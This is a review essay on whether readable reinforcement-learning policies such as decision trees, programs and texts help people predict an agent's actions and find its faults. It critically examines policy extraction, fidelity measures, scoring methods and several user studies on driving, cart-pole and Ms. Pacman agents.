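# Do readable policies help people find an agent's failures? The experiments and their results

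## What readers of a policy are asked to do, and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated road, and receives a numerical score after each action. Training adjusts the agent to make its total score as high as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent can meet. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large array of numerical weights that a person cannot understand by reading.

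A policy can be written in a form that people can follow step by step, such as a decision tree, a short program or a list of rules. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers from the years up to 2024 and counted 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one. A common argument for readable policies is that people who can read a policy can find its mistakes before they do damage. Few researchers have tested this claim with people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, report that of the 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents that an earlier survey covered, only 16 included a user study. The existing studies are also hard to compare, because researchers have used quite different tasks to test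 whether people understand a policy.

### States, actions and rewards

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, usually a list of features such as the gap to the car ahead or the position of a ball on a screen. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. A policy, written π, specifies how the agent chooses an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability. The environment has a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function, which gives the score. The agent aims for the highest total reward over a run, often with later rewards discounted.

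The reward may not match what a person would call good behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network to balance a pole on a cart and copied it into a decision tree. The tree earned the maximum reward of 200, but neither it nor the network was stable in the engineer's sense, which requires the pole to settle towards upright. The reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height. An engineer who wanted stability would call this behaviour a failure, meaning a visible action or outcome that is wrong by the user's standard. The error in the rule that causes a failure is called a fault, or bug.

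### Copying a network into a tree

Extraction starts from a network that already performs well. The programmer runs it in the environment and records each state it reaches and the action it takes there. A standard tree-fitting algorithm then looks for tests on the features ("is the ball left of the paddle?") that sort the states into groups with the same action. The resulting tree will make some mistakes, and one wrong move can lead to a state that the network never reached, for which the data contains no example. This can lead to further mistakes. The programmer therefore lets the tree play, records the states it reaches, looks up what the network would have done in each, adds those pairs to the data and fits a new tree. The programmer repeats this for a set number of rounds and keeps the best tree.

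This loop is an algorithm called DAgger, and it is still in use. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first uses it to turn the agent into a tree. The loop seems to help. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies of several kinds to trained networks, and the copies fitted without the loop did worse on simple control problems and simulated robots.

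VIPER, the extraction algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, weights each state by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from state s onwards and Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first. The weight is the expected reward lost by making the worst possible move, so a state where one mistake loses the game counts for much more than a state where any move will do. On the Atari game Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 7,967 nodes (tests and end points together) without the weighting and 769 with it.

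The usual check on a copy is its fidelity, the share of sampled states in which it takes the same action as the network. *ReShap* (2026) reports this as "action agreement". Exact agreement is rare when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. *ORCAID* (2026) uses the mean squared difference instead, and separately reports how much of the network's reward the copy earns.

A copy of a policy can agree with the original in almost every state and still earn far less reward than a copy that rarely agrees with it. Bastani and colleagues construct a game on a chain of states in which the best policy walks left and then, in one particular state, turns down to collect a reward of T. A copy that always goes left differs from the best policy only in that state, but it earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it collects a reward of T − α at the far end, where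 α is smaller than 1.

An unfaithful copy of a policy can mislead someone looking for faults, because it can have faults that the original lacks. The same paper describes a 31-node tree that played a toy version of Pong perfectly in testing. A solver that checks every possible starting state then found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle oscillates and may miss. The original network did not have this failure, though according to a footnote it may have had others that nobody could check for.

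A copy can also hide faults, which is harder to notice. Suppose a network brakes for no reason in one state out of 200. A tree too small to have a separate end point for that state still has 99.5% fidelity, but it doesn't reproduce the needless braking. A reader who correctly finds nothing wrong with the tree would be mistaken to conclude the same about the network.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts fidelity on samples with a stricter standard, under which the copy and the original must give the same output for every input in the domain. Vidal and Schiffer met that standard in 2020 for ensembles, models that pool the votes of many trees. They also proved that deciding whether one tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Work that extracts a model from a neural network normally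 reports only fidelity on samples. A copy that scores well on this measure may still lack what made the network worth copying. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found several high-fidelity copies that predicted the data worse than a plain linear model fitted to the data directly. Those networks predicted numbers and did not act, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

An experiment with a tree extracted from a network measures whether people can find faults in the tree. Those faults are also the agent's if the tree is deployed, but if the network is deployed instead, how well the results apply to it is a separate question.

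### A highway car

Here is a complete policy for a car on a highway, written as a tree.

```
Is the gap ahead under 20 m?
    no  -> keep speed
    yes -> Is the space to the left empty?
               yes -> move left
               no  -> brake
```

Its depth, the largest number of tests on any path, is two. It has three leaves, the end points that name an action.

Suppose the car is 18 m behind a lorry with nothing beside it on the left, but another car in the left lane is 15 m back and closing at 10 m/s. The answer to both questions is yes, so the policy moves left, and the other car closes the 15 m gap in 1.5 seconds. The failure is a collision or an emergency stop by the other driver, and the fault that causes it is that no test in the tree checks for traffic approaching from behind.

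Anyone who can answer two yes-or-no questions will correctly predict "move left" here, and the agent's action in every other state, but can still miss the fault. The tree doesn't include the speed of a car behind, which would expose the fault, so readers have to think of it from their own experience of driving.

Unlike a policy, a specification sets constraints and leaves open how the agent meets them. For the same car, it might require staying at least 5 m behind the vehicle ahead and changing lanes only into an empty space. Braking early or changing lanes unhurriedly would satisfy these constraints, but so would pulling out in front of the fast car. The reader therefore has to consider every behavior the specification allows, rather than the one action a deterministic policy gives for each state.

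Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, had people judge constraints on a robot in a capture-the-flag game, and counted a specification as valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. A reader who finds a losing plan that satisfies the specification can therefore call it invalid, but to call it valid they must rule out all such plans. Earlier studies of formal logic had mostly asked an easier question, whether one given run satisfies a formula, which readers can answer without imagining other runs.

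### Four tasks that pass for understanding

In forward simulation, the participant receives a state and predicts the action the agent will take. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use the term for predicting a model's output on a given input. They also define counterfactual simulation, in which the participant sees an input with its output and predicts what happens when the input changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same definitions for language models. With a tree, the participant can do forward simulation mechanically. The human study in *ReShap* had four questions on one tree, each giving a set of values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", and a person can follow these values down the branches without knowing what feature 2 is.

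Validation is the task of judging whether every behaviour that a policy or specification permits is acceptable. Readers have to think up the dangerous states themselves, work out what the action would lead to, and judge the result by their own standard. They also have to cover the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues draw on an older distinction between computing one action and reading an entire policy, and point out that computing one action doesn't require reading all of a tree. On the 769-node Pong tree, computing an action takes at most 16 tests, while reading the policy means covering 385 leaves. Reading effort therefore grows with size far faster for validation than for prediction.

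To locate a fault, a reader has to say what is wrong with the rule. "It never checks behind" names a fault that an engineer can act on, whereas "It will crash" only reports a failure. In the toy Pong case, after the solver had produced a losing start, Bastani and colleagues examined it by hand, found a region of states where the tree's action was plainly bad, and added a test at the top of the tree to override it. They also found that a slightly longer paddle removed the failure but left the bad rule unchanged, which shows that a person can see a failure, and even remove it, without locating the fault.

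Experimenters also show people two agents and ask which is flawed or which is better. Towers and colleagues describe a study by Septon and others in which participants chose between agents trained on different reward functions. This can be by far the easiest of the four tasks. If the highway tree is shown beside a second tree with one more test, "is a car approaching fast on the left?", the extra line shows readers what the first tree lacks. Many people who would never have noticed the omission on their own will then pick the right tree. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both agents share.

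People who are good at one of these tasks may be bad at another. An experienced driver might predict badly because they misread the tree's branches, but still ask immediately about the car behind.

### Scoring the answers

An accuracy figure means little without the score that guessing would get. The highway policy has three actions, so random guessing gets 33% on average. But if the car keeps its speed in 80% of the sampled states, a participant who always answers "keep speed" gets 80% without looking at the tree. When participants choose between two agents, random guessing gets 50%. In validation, a participant who approves everything gets a score equal to the share of acceptable items in the test.

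Hase and Bansal designed their experiment around this problem. They tested 32 undergraduates on classifiers with two possible outputs, balanced the items so that knowing the true answer did not reveal the model's answer, and measured each person before and after they saw any explanations. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 70% of outputs in the forward test. With both kinds of data pooled, no explanation method changed that figure by more than six percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A study that reported only the score after explanations could have credited them with accuracy that participants mostly had beforehand.

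Towers and colleagues asked 100 participants which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing, with four questions for each type of explanation. When the explanation was a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice, 67 participants got at least one answer right, compared with about 68 expected from guessing.

Fault-finding tasks need different measures because participants have no fixed list of options to choose from. Recall is the share of the faults present that a participant reports. Precision is the share of a participant's reports that are real faults. If an agent has four known faults and a participant reports five, of which two are real, recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/5, or 40%. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. A participant who lists twenty complaints that include all four faults has 100% recall but only 20%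 precision, while one who reports a single real fault and nothing else has 100% precision but only 25% recall.

Both measures also assume that somebody knows every fault in the policy. This is difficult even for the highway tree. It uses a fixed threshold of 20 m, which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers in two-thirds of a second. A participant could reasonably object to that, whether or not the experimenter had listed it as a fault. Precision in particular depends on how inclusive the list is.

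Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 points. Someone who is 60% sure of each and gets six right is calibrated on average, but because they are equally sure of every answer, they can't use their confidence to tell which four to distrust. Calibration is useful to a safety reviewer mainly when it helps them decide which answers to recheck. Towers and colleagues found that whether confidence tracked accuracy depended on the type of explanation. When participants saw a video of the agent in a similar situation, accuracy rose from 31% on answers they marked "unconfident" to 60% on those they marked "very confident". When they read a sentence naming the agent's next action, their "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing,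 though with 48 answers the difference may be noise.

### Why ratings of understanding will not do

A cheaper method is to ask participants how well they understood. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make the case against relying on it. Their complaint is that ratings of confidence or understanding record opinions about an explanation, and researchers then announce that the explanation works without having tested it on its purpose or its audience. Ratings may also shift with the wording of a question and with who happens to be answering, which makes them hard to reproduce. What should count instead, in their view, is actionability: whether an explanation changes what people do, as measured by tasks with a checkable answer. (The word "objective" needs care here. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*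 (2022) reserves it for measures that involve no people at all, such as the agent's reward.)

The paper is an argument with worked illustrations and reports no experiment, but data from other studies support it. Hase and Bansal had already found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. The later Ms. Pacman study shows this more clearly. Participants rated their understanding of the similar-situation video and the next-action sentence almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, but their accuracy was 53.0% with the video and 28.7% with the sentence. A forecast of the agent's future rewards got the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy, 34.9%.

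Gyevnar and Towers recommend keeping ratings but collecting them alongside test scores, because a person with a firm but false belief about an agent may be worse off than one who saw no explanation. They also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, as a baseline for guesswork and bias.

Their list of measures for debugging seems the weakest part of the argument, because none requires participants to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable or to find an error in the rule. They list predicting the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, identifying a change of state that would alter its action, and the time participants take. They grant that the next action can be easy to guess, and that predicting it explains little when an agent takes thousands of actions in a run. A reader of the highway tree could predict every action, and name the change that turns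 "move left" into "brake", without considering the car behind.

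## Predicting a self-driving car from a tree, a program or a text

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) also reports an experiment on highway driving. The 231 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, predicted the actions of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw the same policy as a decision tree, a program or one of two texts. People with the tree predicted better than people with either text, but participants rated the simpler text more useful than the tree.

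Three papers report the same experiment, with the same 231 participants, so its result in favour of trees should count once. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), a revision of a 2021 paper, gives the experiment one section. The rest of that paper is about translating driving instructions from everyday English into decision trees and then improving the trees by reinforcement learning. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) is a preprint devoted to the experiment, and the journal article followed a year later.

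### One policy in four formats

The car drives on a three-lane highway where all the traffic moves in the same direction. Its policy is a complete tree of depth three, with seven tests and eight leaves. It comes from a collection of 200 policies that other Mechanical Turk workers had written for the earlier paper. Those workers saw pictures and a description of the highway, dragged tests and actions from a fixed list into an empty tree with fifteen boxes, and then described the same policy in their own words. A complete tree fills all fifteen boxes, so this policy is the largest size in the collection.

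Although the article is about reinforcement learning agents, a person wrote this agent's policy. This makes the experiment cleaner in one respect, because the tree is the rule that drives the car and so its fidelity is perfect. The tree is probably also easier to read than a learned one, because the workers could use only tests that the researchers had already put into words. A trained agent on this highway receives the positions and velocities of the four nearest cars as numbers, and the first test in its tree might well be on the sideways speed of the third-nearest car.

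The authors wrote the policy out in four ways:

- a tree diagram
- a plain text, which a template produced from the tree
- a simplified text, with easier wording and indented lines
- a program of if-else statements in pseudo-code

Every format contained the whole policy, and each participant saw only one format. If the groups were equal in size, about 58 people saw each format.

### Four clips, seen twice

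Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. In one version the car reaches a finish line, and in the other it crashes into another car at the end. The same policy drove the car in both. Participants could scroll up and replay their video at any time.

They then watched four eight-second clips from different stretches of highway and chose what the car would do next from five options. Most options described a short sequence, such as "move right and speed up" or "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead", and one was "none of the above". After each choice they rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In the second phase they did the same four tasks again with the policy in front of them. Finally, they filled out a questionnaire about the explanation. The session took 18 minutes on average, and participants earned $4.

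This is forward simulation, but people had to do more than follow branches. They had to judge from a clip which tests were true, follow the branches to an action, and imagine how the traffic would look when the car chose its next action. The human study in *ReShap*, by contrast, gave people the value of every feature. Here, a wrong answer could come from misjudging a gap in the clip as easily as from misreading the policy. Random guessing would get an average of 0.8 of the four questions right.

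Everyone had an explanation on the second attempt, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of seeing the same clips again. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation for this reason. Comparisons between formats don't have this problem, because all the groups had a second look. But if people did better with the tree than with the text, the tree may have helped them, or the text may have led them to abandon good first guesses. The second possibility is plausible, since one participant who had the program complained that it made them "second guess" their initial choice.

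### A score that mixes accuracy and confidence

Tambwekar and Gombolay combine predictions and confidence ratings into one number. They convert each rating to a value c, from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1.0 for "extremely confident", in steps of 0.2. They set δ to +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Then

```
score = sum of c × δ after the explanation
        − sum of c × δ before the explanation
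```

where each sum covers the four clips. The lowest possible score is −8 and the highest is 8.

Suppose someone gets three of the four right both before and after reading the explanation, but their confidence in every answer rises from 0.4 to 1.0. Their sum rises from 3 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8 to 3 × 1.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, a gain of 1.2 points with no improvement in accuracy. Someone who goes from two right to three at a steady confidence of 0.6 also gains 1.2 points, and has learned something. Worse, someone who drops from four right at a confidence of 0.2 to three right at 1.0 gains 1.2 points too.

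The formula is meant to credit people for being confident when they are right and hesitant when they are wrong, but it does this only roughly. A person who states confidence c and whose chance of being right is p can expect c(2p − 1) points, which is largest at c = 1.0 whenever p is above one half. Someone who is 60% sure would therefore score best, on average, by claiming to be certain. Participants had no reason to game the formula, since they were paid for completing the study, but a high score is no evidence of good calibration. Each person gave eight confidence ratings, enough to compare people's confidence in their right and wrong answers, but the paper reports confidence only as a weight inside these combined measures. It also reports the plain number of right answers after the explanation, which is easier to interpret.

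Recomputing the score from the definitions in the 2023 preprint can give wrong results, because they swap "before" and "after" for δ but not for c. Confidence after the explanation therefore multiplies correctness before it. Under these definitions, a person who went from four wrong answers to four right ones at a steady confidence of 0.6 would score −4.8 instead of +4.8. The journal version corrects the definitions and reports the same estimates, so the mistake was probably in the description and not in the analysis.

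### People predicted better with the tree

The paper uses regression to estimate the difference between formats while allowing for other differences between people, such as how many questions they got right before the explanation. It lists these significant differences for prediction.

| Measure | Comparison | Lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after the explanation, out of 4 | Tree over simplified text | 1.257 | 0.374 |
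| | Tree over plain text | 1.138 | 0.355 |
| The same, weighted by confidence | Tree over simplified text | 0.571 | 0.167 |
| | Tree over plain text | 0.480 | 0.160 |
| Before-and-after score | Tree over simplified text | 2.517 | 0.558 |
| | Program over simplified text | 1.414 | 0.555 |

The lead of 1.257 answers out of four is 31 percentage points. Given the standard error, or uncertainty, of this estimate, the true lead is plausibly between roughly half an answer and two answers.

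The tree's lead in the before-and-after score is harder to interpret. Turning a wrong answer into a right one at a confidence of 0.6 adds 1.2 points, so 1.257 extra right answers would add about 1.5. Unless people with the tree were almost certain of those answers, something else contributed to the 2.5-point lead, such as higher confidence in answers they already had right. This doubt is stronger for the program. It led simplified text on this score, but the authors list no matching lead in the number of right answers, so part of its lead may have come from higher confidence.

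Tambwekar and colleagues reported that their statistical model of the number of right answers passed a check on whether its errors follow a bell curve (p = 0.08). But the journal article lists p < 0.05 for normality on the same measure, which would ordinarily mean that the model failed. This discrepancy is unlikely to overturn the tree's advantage over the texts, because the study had 231 participants and the tree's leads were more than three standard errors.

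### The format people preferred

The final questionnaire came from research on whether people will adopt a new technology. It had sixteen statements, such as "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance", about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use. An earlier team wrote the statements for online services, and Tambwekar and Gombolay replaced "e-service" with "explainable agent".

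Participants rated the simplified text more useful than the program, by an estimated 47.6, and more useful than the tree, by an estimated 29.1, each with a standard error of 12.5. These estimates come from ratings that had been through a Box-Cox transformation, a power function that makes lopsided data more symmetrical, so they show which format people rated higher but not by how many rating points. Participants rated the program lowest for ease of use, significantly below the tree and both texts. They were also more inclined to use the simplified text than the program. Format had no significant effect on trust.

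Participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree (p < 0.05), but the paper reports no other significant preference for a text over the tree. On ease of use, it reports no significant difference between the tree and either text. The paper summarises these results as a preference for language over trees, which is broader than they support. Its discussion also gives p < 0.001 for the preference for language, but that value comes from the comparison with the program.

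The questionnaire's wording also makes it unclear what people were rating. "I trust this explainable agent" could refer to the car's driving, the text beside it or both. Someone who thought the car drove badly might give it a low rating even if the explanation described its driving clearly.

Still, people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree but gave about 1.2 fewer right answers with it. A developer who chose between the two by usefulness ratings alone would have picked the worse one for prediction. The Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues had a similar result with a different agent and different kinds of explanation, which makes the finding more convincing.

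Participants' comments suggest why a format might put people off. One person called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Another, who had the simplified text, thought that some of its sentences "could have been combined". A third, who described themselves as "better with visual learning", ignored the text and relied on the video. Across all participants, however, whether people called themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to their predictions or ratings. Some people also criticized the tree, including one who wanted animated instructions on how to use it. Another participant found that the tree helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the AI's decisions.

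Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that developers should fit explanations to the individual. They cite a 2024 study by Silva and others in which an assistant chose explanations by balancing what people liked against how well they performed. Participants inappropriately followed the assistant less often than when it chose by preference alone. This supports personalisation only if the developer measures performance as well as preference.

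### Computer-science experience

The 231 participants rated their own experience of computer science on a four-point scale, and 46 reported having some. More experience shifted both performance and preference away from the texts and towards the tree and the program. On the before-and-after score, people with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text, by 2.160 points compared with the tree and 1.436 compared with the program. Experience also reduced the texts' advantage over the program in usefulness, by 19.7 for the simplified text and 14.1 for the plain one on the transformed scale.

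The published estimates do not settle whether the tree helped people without such experience at all. Tambwekar and colleagues report that low experience shifted the number of right answers by 1.012 in favour of the simplified text over the tree. If the tree's overall lead of 1.257 describes people with more experience, its lead among everyone else is only about a quarter of an answer. The same subtraction for the plain text, 1.138 − 1.043, gives a lead of about a tenth. On that reading, the tree's advantage is almost entirely among people with some background in computing.

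But the subtraction is valid only if the headline figures refer to experienced participants, and the paper does not state whether they do. Its confidence-weighted results suggest that they refer to inexperienced participants. In those results, the tree's lead over the simplified text grows by 0.343 with more experience, on top of a headline lead of 0.571, which sounds as though inexperienced people had already benefited. The data are confidential under the terms of the ethics approval, so outsiders would have to request access to rerun the model.

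On either reading, the evidence about experienced people comes from a small group. If the 46 were split evenly across the formats, about a dozen saw the tree. They also rated their own experience, and the paper suggests replacing that rating with a short test in future. People who review policies for a living presumably have more practice with trees and code than most of these participants, so the formats could rank differently for them.

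### What the crash video changed

People who had seen the car reach the finish line reported a better attitude towards the agent than people who had seen it crash. The estimated difference was 12.0 on another transformed scale, with a standard error of 4.6. The video had no significant effect on ratings of usefulness or ease of use, intention to use the agent, or the before-and-after score. Seeing the crash therefore seems to have worsened people's attitude towards the agent without making them better or worse at using the explanation.

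The video's effect on trust is unclear. The 2023 preprint lists trust among the things the video did not affect. The journal article reports a test suggesting that the video affected trust considerably, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions, and the article draws no firm conclusion. The researchers suspect that people watching a small simulation on a website don't feel the consequences of a crash, which might explain why their trust did not depend on the format of the explanation either.

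Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a 2023 study by Vered and others in which people made less accurate decisions after getting a bad first impression of the agent from seeing it fail. That study used explanations of single moves, not of a whole policy. This difference may matter, because a person who can read the whole policy has less need to generalise from one bad run.

### No question about faults

The paper presents the experiment as a step towards "explanatory debugging", in which people use explanations to find and repair a system's faults, but participants were not asked to do this. They predicted the car's actions and filled in a survey. They did not have to judge whether the car's behaviour was acceptable or say which part of its policy was at fault.

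Some participants had watched the car crash, could replay the crash from the top of every page, and had the complete policy in front of them in the second phase. The researchers could have asked them which branch led to the crash and what test would have prevented it. Their answers would have shown whether the tree helps people trace a visible failure to the fault behind it. The researchers could also have asked the participants who saw the car finish a harder question, whether the policy that had just succeeded was safe. A confident yes would have been wrong, because the same policy produced the crash that the other participants saw.

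The study's use of expectations also differs from what a safety reviewer needs. It used driving because most people already have an idea of how a car should behave on a highway, and it was meant to test how well an explanation could move people from that idea to what this car actually does. Suppose a participant expects the car to brake behind slower traffic, as a sensible driver would. The tree then shows that the car will keep its speed, and the participant changes their answer to "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead". If the car does that, the number of right answers goes up by one. A reviewer should report this gap between expected and actual behaviour, but a participant could answer correctly without ever remarking that the car ought to have braked.

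So the experiment is good evidence that format affects forward simulation, at least for a small policy, but it doesn't show whether the tree would also have been best for finding faults. A tree lets people quickly find the one path that applies to a clip, but a list of sentences might be no worse for reading every path. Siu and colleagues compared formats for validation in their capture-the-flag game.

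The other limit is that all four formats presented the same fifteen-box policy, so the study doesn't test how the ranking would change as policies grow. A policy with eight leaves fits in a short paragraph or in a diagram on one screen. One as large as the 385-leaf Pong tree would take many pages of text, and its diagram would need so much scrolling that it could lose the advantage it had here.

A larger tree from a trained agent would also raise the question of fidelity again. Tambwekar and Gombolay are interested in differentiable decision trees, which replace each yes-or-no test with a gradual one so that a program can train the tree like a neural network. A gradual test may weigh several features at once. To make the tree readable, the programmer keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each test. In an example from Tambwekar and colleagues, one test adds 0.6 times one feature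 to 0.5 times another and leans towards "yes" if the total is above zero. The readable version checks only whether the first feature is above zero. With values of 0.4 and −0.6, the trained test gives 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06 and leans towards "no", while the readable one gives "yes". Earlier work found that such trees can keep their performance after this step, but a participant who followed the readable tree perfectly could still mispredict the trained agent.

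## Working out an agent's action by hand

Predicting an agent's action is much simpler than in the driving experiment if researchers supply the numbers that describe the state. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) set this task with policies for balancing a pole on a cart, and two 2026 papers used a policy for the Atari game Ms. Pacman. All three papers present their studies as evidence for readable policies, but none gives the percentage of correct answers in its main text.

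### Three policies for a balancing pole

Silva and colleagues trained differentiable decision trees, which start with gradual tests that a programmer later sharpens into yes-or-no questions. They then gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three policies that push the cart left or right: a sharpened tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action and every "no" leads to the next rule. Participants traced each policy to predict its action in five states. They also rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers timed them.

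Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The average ratings and times appear only in a chart, but the test statistics give some idea of the size of the effects. The statistic for ratings, F(2, 28) = 19.12, implies that format accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings after removing differences between people. The statistic for time is 26, and its maximum for 15 people and three formats is 30. It would reach 30 only if the order of the formats from fastest to slowest were the same for every participant, so the order must have been nearly the same for all of them.

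People seem to have liked the tree best but worked fastest with the rule list. Compared with the network, the tree had the larger advantage in ratings (t = 6.02, against 4.24 for the list), and the list had the larger advantage in speed (z = 5.23, against 4.07 for the tree). The paper reports no direct test between the tree and the list, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

The abstract claims "statistically significant results" for interpretability, but these are results for ratings and completion times. Most people could probably follow so simple a tree, but the paper does not report how many predictions were right. This is a serious gap because guessing is the quickest way through the questionnaire, and with two actions a guesser gets about half the answers right.

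The network was also unusually simple. The best network for this task had no hidden layer, so it only added up weighted inputs, and the researchers then reduced its weights to binary values to make the sums easier. After the questionnaire, they showed participants the full network, and participants consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had been given it. People would therefore have done even worse with a real network, but the experiment mostly compares following thresholds with doing sums. *ReShap*, one of the two Ms. Pacman papers, counts a weighted sum as an interpretable policy. Its policy for the same cart is −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018, where x and ẋ are the cart's position and speed, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and rate of turn.

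The two readable policies differed in quality, too. The sharpened tree earned an average reward of 499.5 out of 500, while the rule list fell from 500 to 414.4 when the researchers sharpened it. None of the prediction questions depended on noticing that one policy was worse than the other. (Sharpening can do much more damage than this. On a game about landing a spacecraft, it took the tree's average from 97.9 to −88.)

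### A Ms. Pacman tree with unnamed features

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested 30 people who had prior training in reinforcement learning. Their agent's network compresses the game screen into 16 numbers. To build a readable policy, they estimated how much each number contributed to the network's choice of action and grouped states with similar contributions into nine clusters, one for each action. They then looked for a state on the border between each pair of clusters, which gave 36 states. They recorded the network's action in each one and fitted a decision tree to the results.

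Participants saw the tree and four game states, and worked out the tree's action in each. The researchers recorded their answers and times, and asked at the end how much they trusted the tree. The paper traces one example like this:

```
Is feature 12 at most 14173.283?   8493.874  -> yes
Is feature 4 at most 2304.729?      530.958  -> yes
Is feature 2 at most 6694.608?     5753.206  -> yes
Take action 7
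```

Nobody can tell from the tree what feature 12 measures, and Qian and Zhao list this loss of meaning as a limitation. Putting the tree into sentences doesn't help. *ReShap* asked a language model to explain a similar trace in terms of the game, but the explanation it produced was that the agent took action 7 because one numbered feature was above its threshold and two others were below theirs.

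It is also hard to know what score guessing would get. Choosing at random among the game's nine actions would get about 11%, but guessing could do better if the agent mostly uses a few of them. Qian and Zhao print ten of the labelled states for this agent, and the action is 6 in seven of them and 7 in the other three. The tree's first test separates the two groups, so if the questions resembled these states, a participant could have done well by reading one line of it.

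The abstract says the method substantially improves human understanding of the agent. The study could not have shown an improvement, because every participant used the same tree and nobody attempted the questions without it or with another format.

### The same questionnaire in two papers

Qian and Zhao also wrote *ReShap*, with a third author. Its human study has 50 participants and uses the same game, tracing task, number of questions and trust-scale wording. *ReShap* builds its tree differently, from every state the network visited in its recorded games, so its participants presumably read a different policy.

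The questions printed in its appendix suggest otherwise. *ReShap*'s tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Most of those values are in the thousands, while the values that *ReShap* quotes from its own Ms. Pacman agent are all below 13. The questions do fit the older tree. The second question gives 6892.513 for feature 12, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6187.522 for feature 2, and these values lead through the three tests above to action 7.

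*ReShap* says it tested people on the tree partly because the tree outperforms the original network. Qian and Zhao had found a slight advantage of this kind, but in *ReShap*'s own results the tree only matches the network.

The team probably reused the questionnaire, and the 50 participants may include the earlier 30. An error in the appendix is also possible. *ReShap* does not cite the earlier paper or mention earlier participants in its account of the study. The papers also describe their samples a little differently, since *ReShap* charts its participants' experience of reinforcement learning, while the earlier paper requires prior training. It seems safest to count the two papers as one experiment on 50 to 80 people rather than as a finding and its replication.

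*ReShap* shows the answers, times and trust ratings in charts but gives no accuracy figure in the text. Even if its participants used the newer tree, they may have read a smaller policy than the one the paper evaluates. The printed trees stop at depth three for legibility, but the reported rewards and fidelity are for the full trees.

### What a correct trace proves

A high score on this task would show that people can execute the notation by hand. Reviewers need this skill because someone who misreads the branches cannot check a policy for faults. But a computer can execute the policy instantly and without mistakes, so the skill helps a reviewer only as a step towards judging the rule.

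If someone swapped "push left" and "push right" at every leaf of the pole-balancing tree, the cart would move the wrong way and the pole would soon fall. Participants would trace the swapped tree just as easily and get the same score, because an answer is correct if it matches the tree's output. Their ratings might change, since one of the statements they rated was "The decision-making process does not make sense". Silva and colleagues did not give half the participants a swapped tree to see whether more of them agreed with that statement, so the ratings can't show whether people would have objected to a bad rule.

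A real policy in *ReShap* illustrates the same point. One of the paper's Ms. Pacman networks took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so the tree extracted from it is a single leaf. The tree has perfect fidelity on those states, and anyone could predict its next action, but the policy is useless for getting around a maze. A reader who knew which movement action 8 stood for would surely notice this, but one who saw only the number might not. *ReShap* reasonably sets this agent aside as uninformative for comparing types of readable policy, but it would have been a good one to ask the participants about.

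A participant who answers four questions also reaches at most four leaves. In the rule list that Silva and colleagues extracted for the spacecraft game, many rules can never apply because earlier rules already cover every case. Someone tracing a state stops at the first rule that applies, so they would never reach these unused rules or have reason to question them.

The tree's action sometimes differs from the network's. The leaf in *ReShap*'s worked example covers 76,141 recorded states, and the network took action 7 in 75,899 of them. A participant who reads the tree correctly and answers "7" is therefore wrong about the network in the other 242 states.

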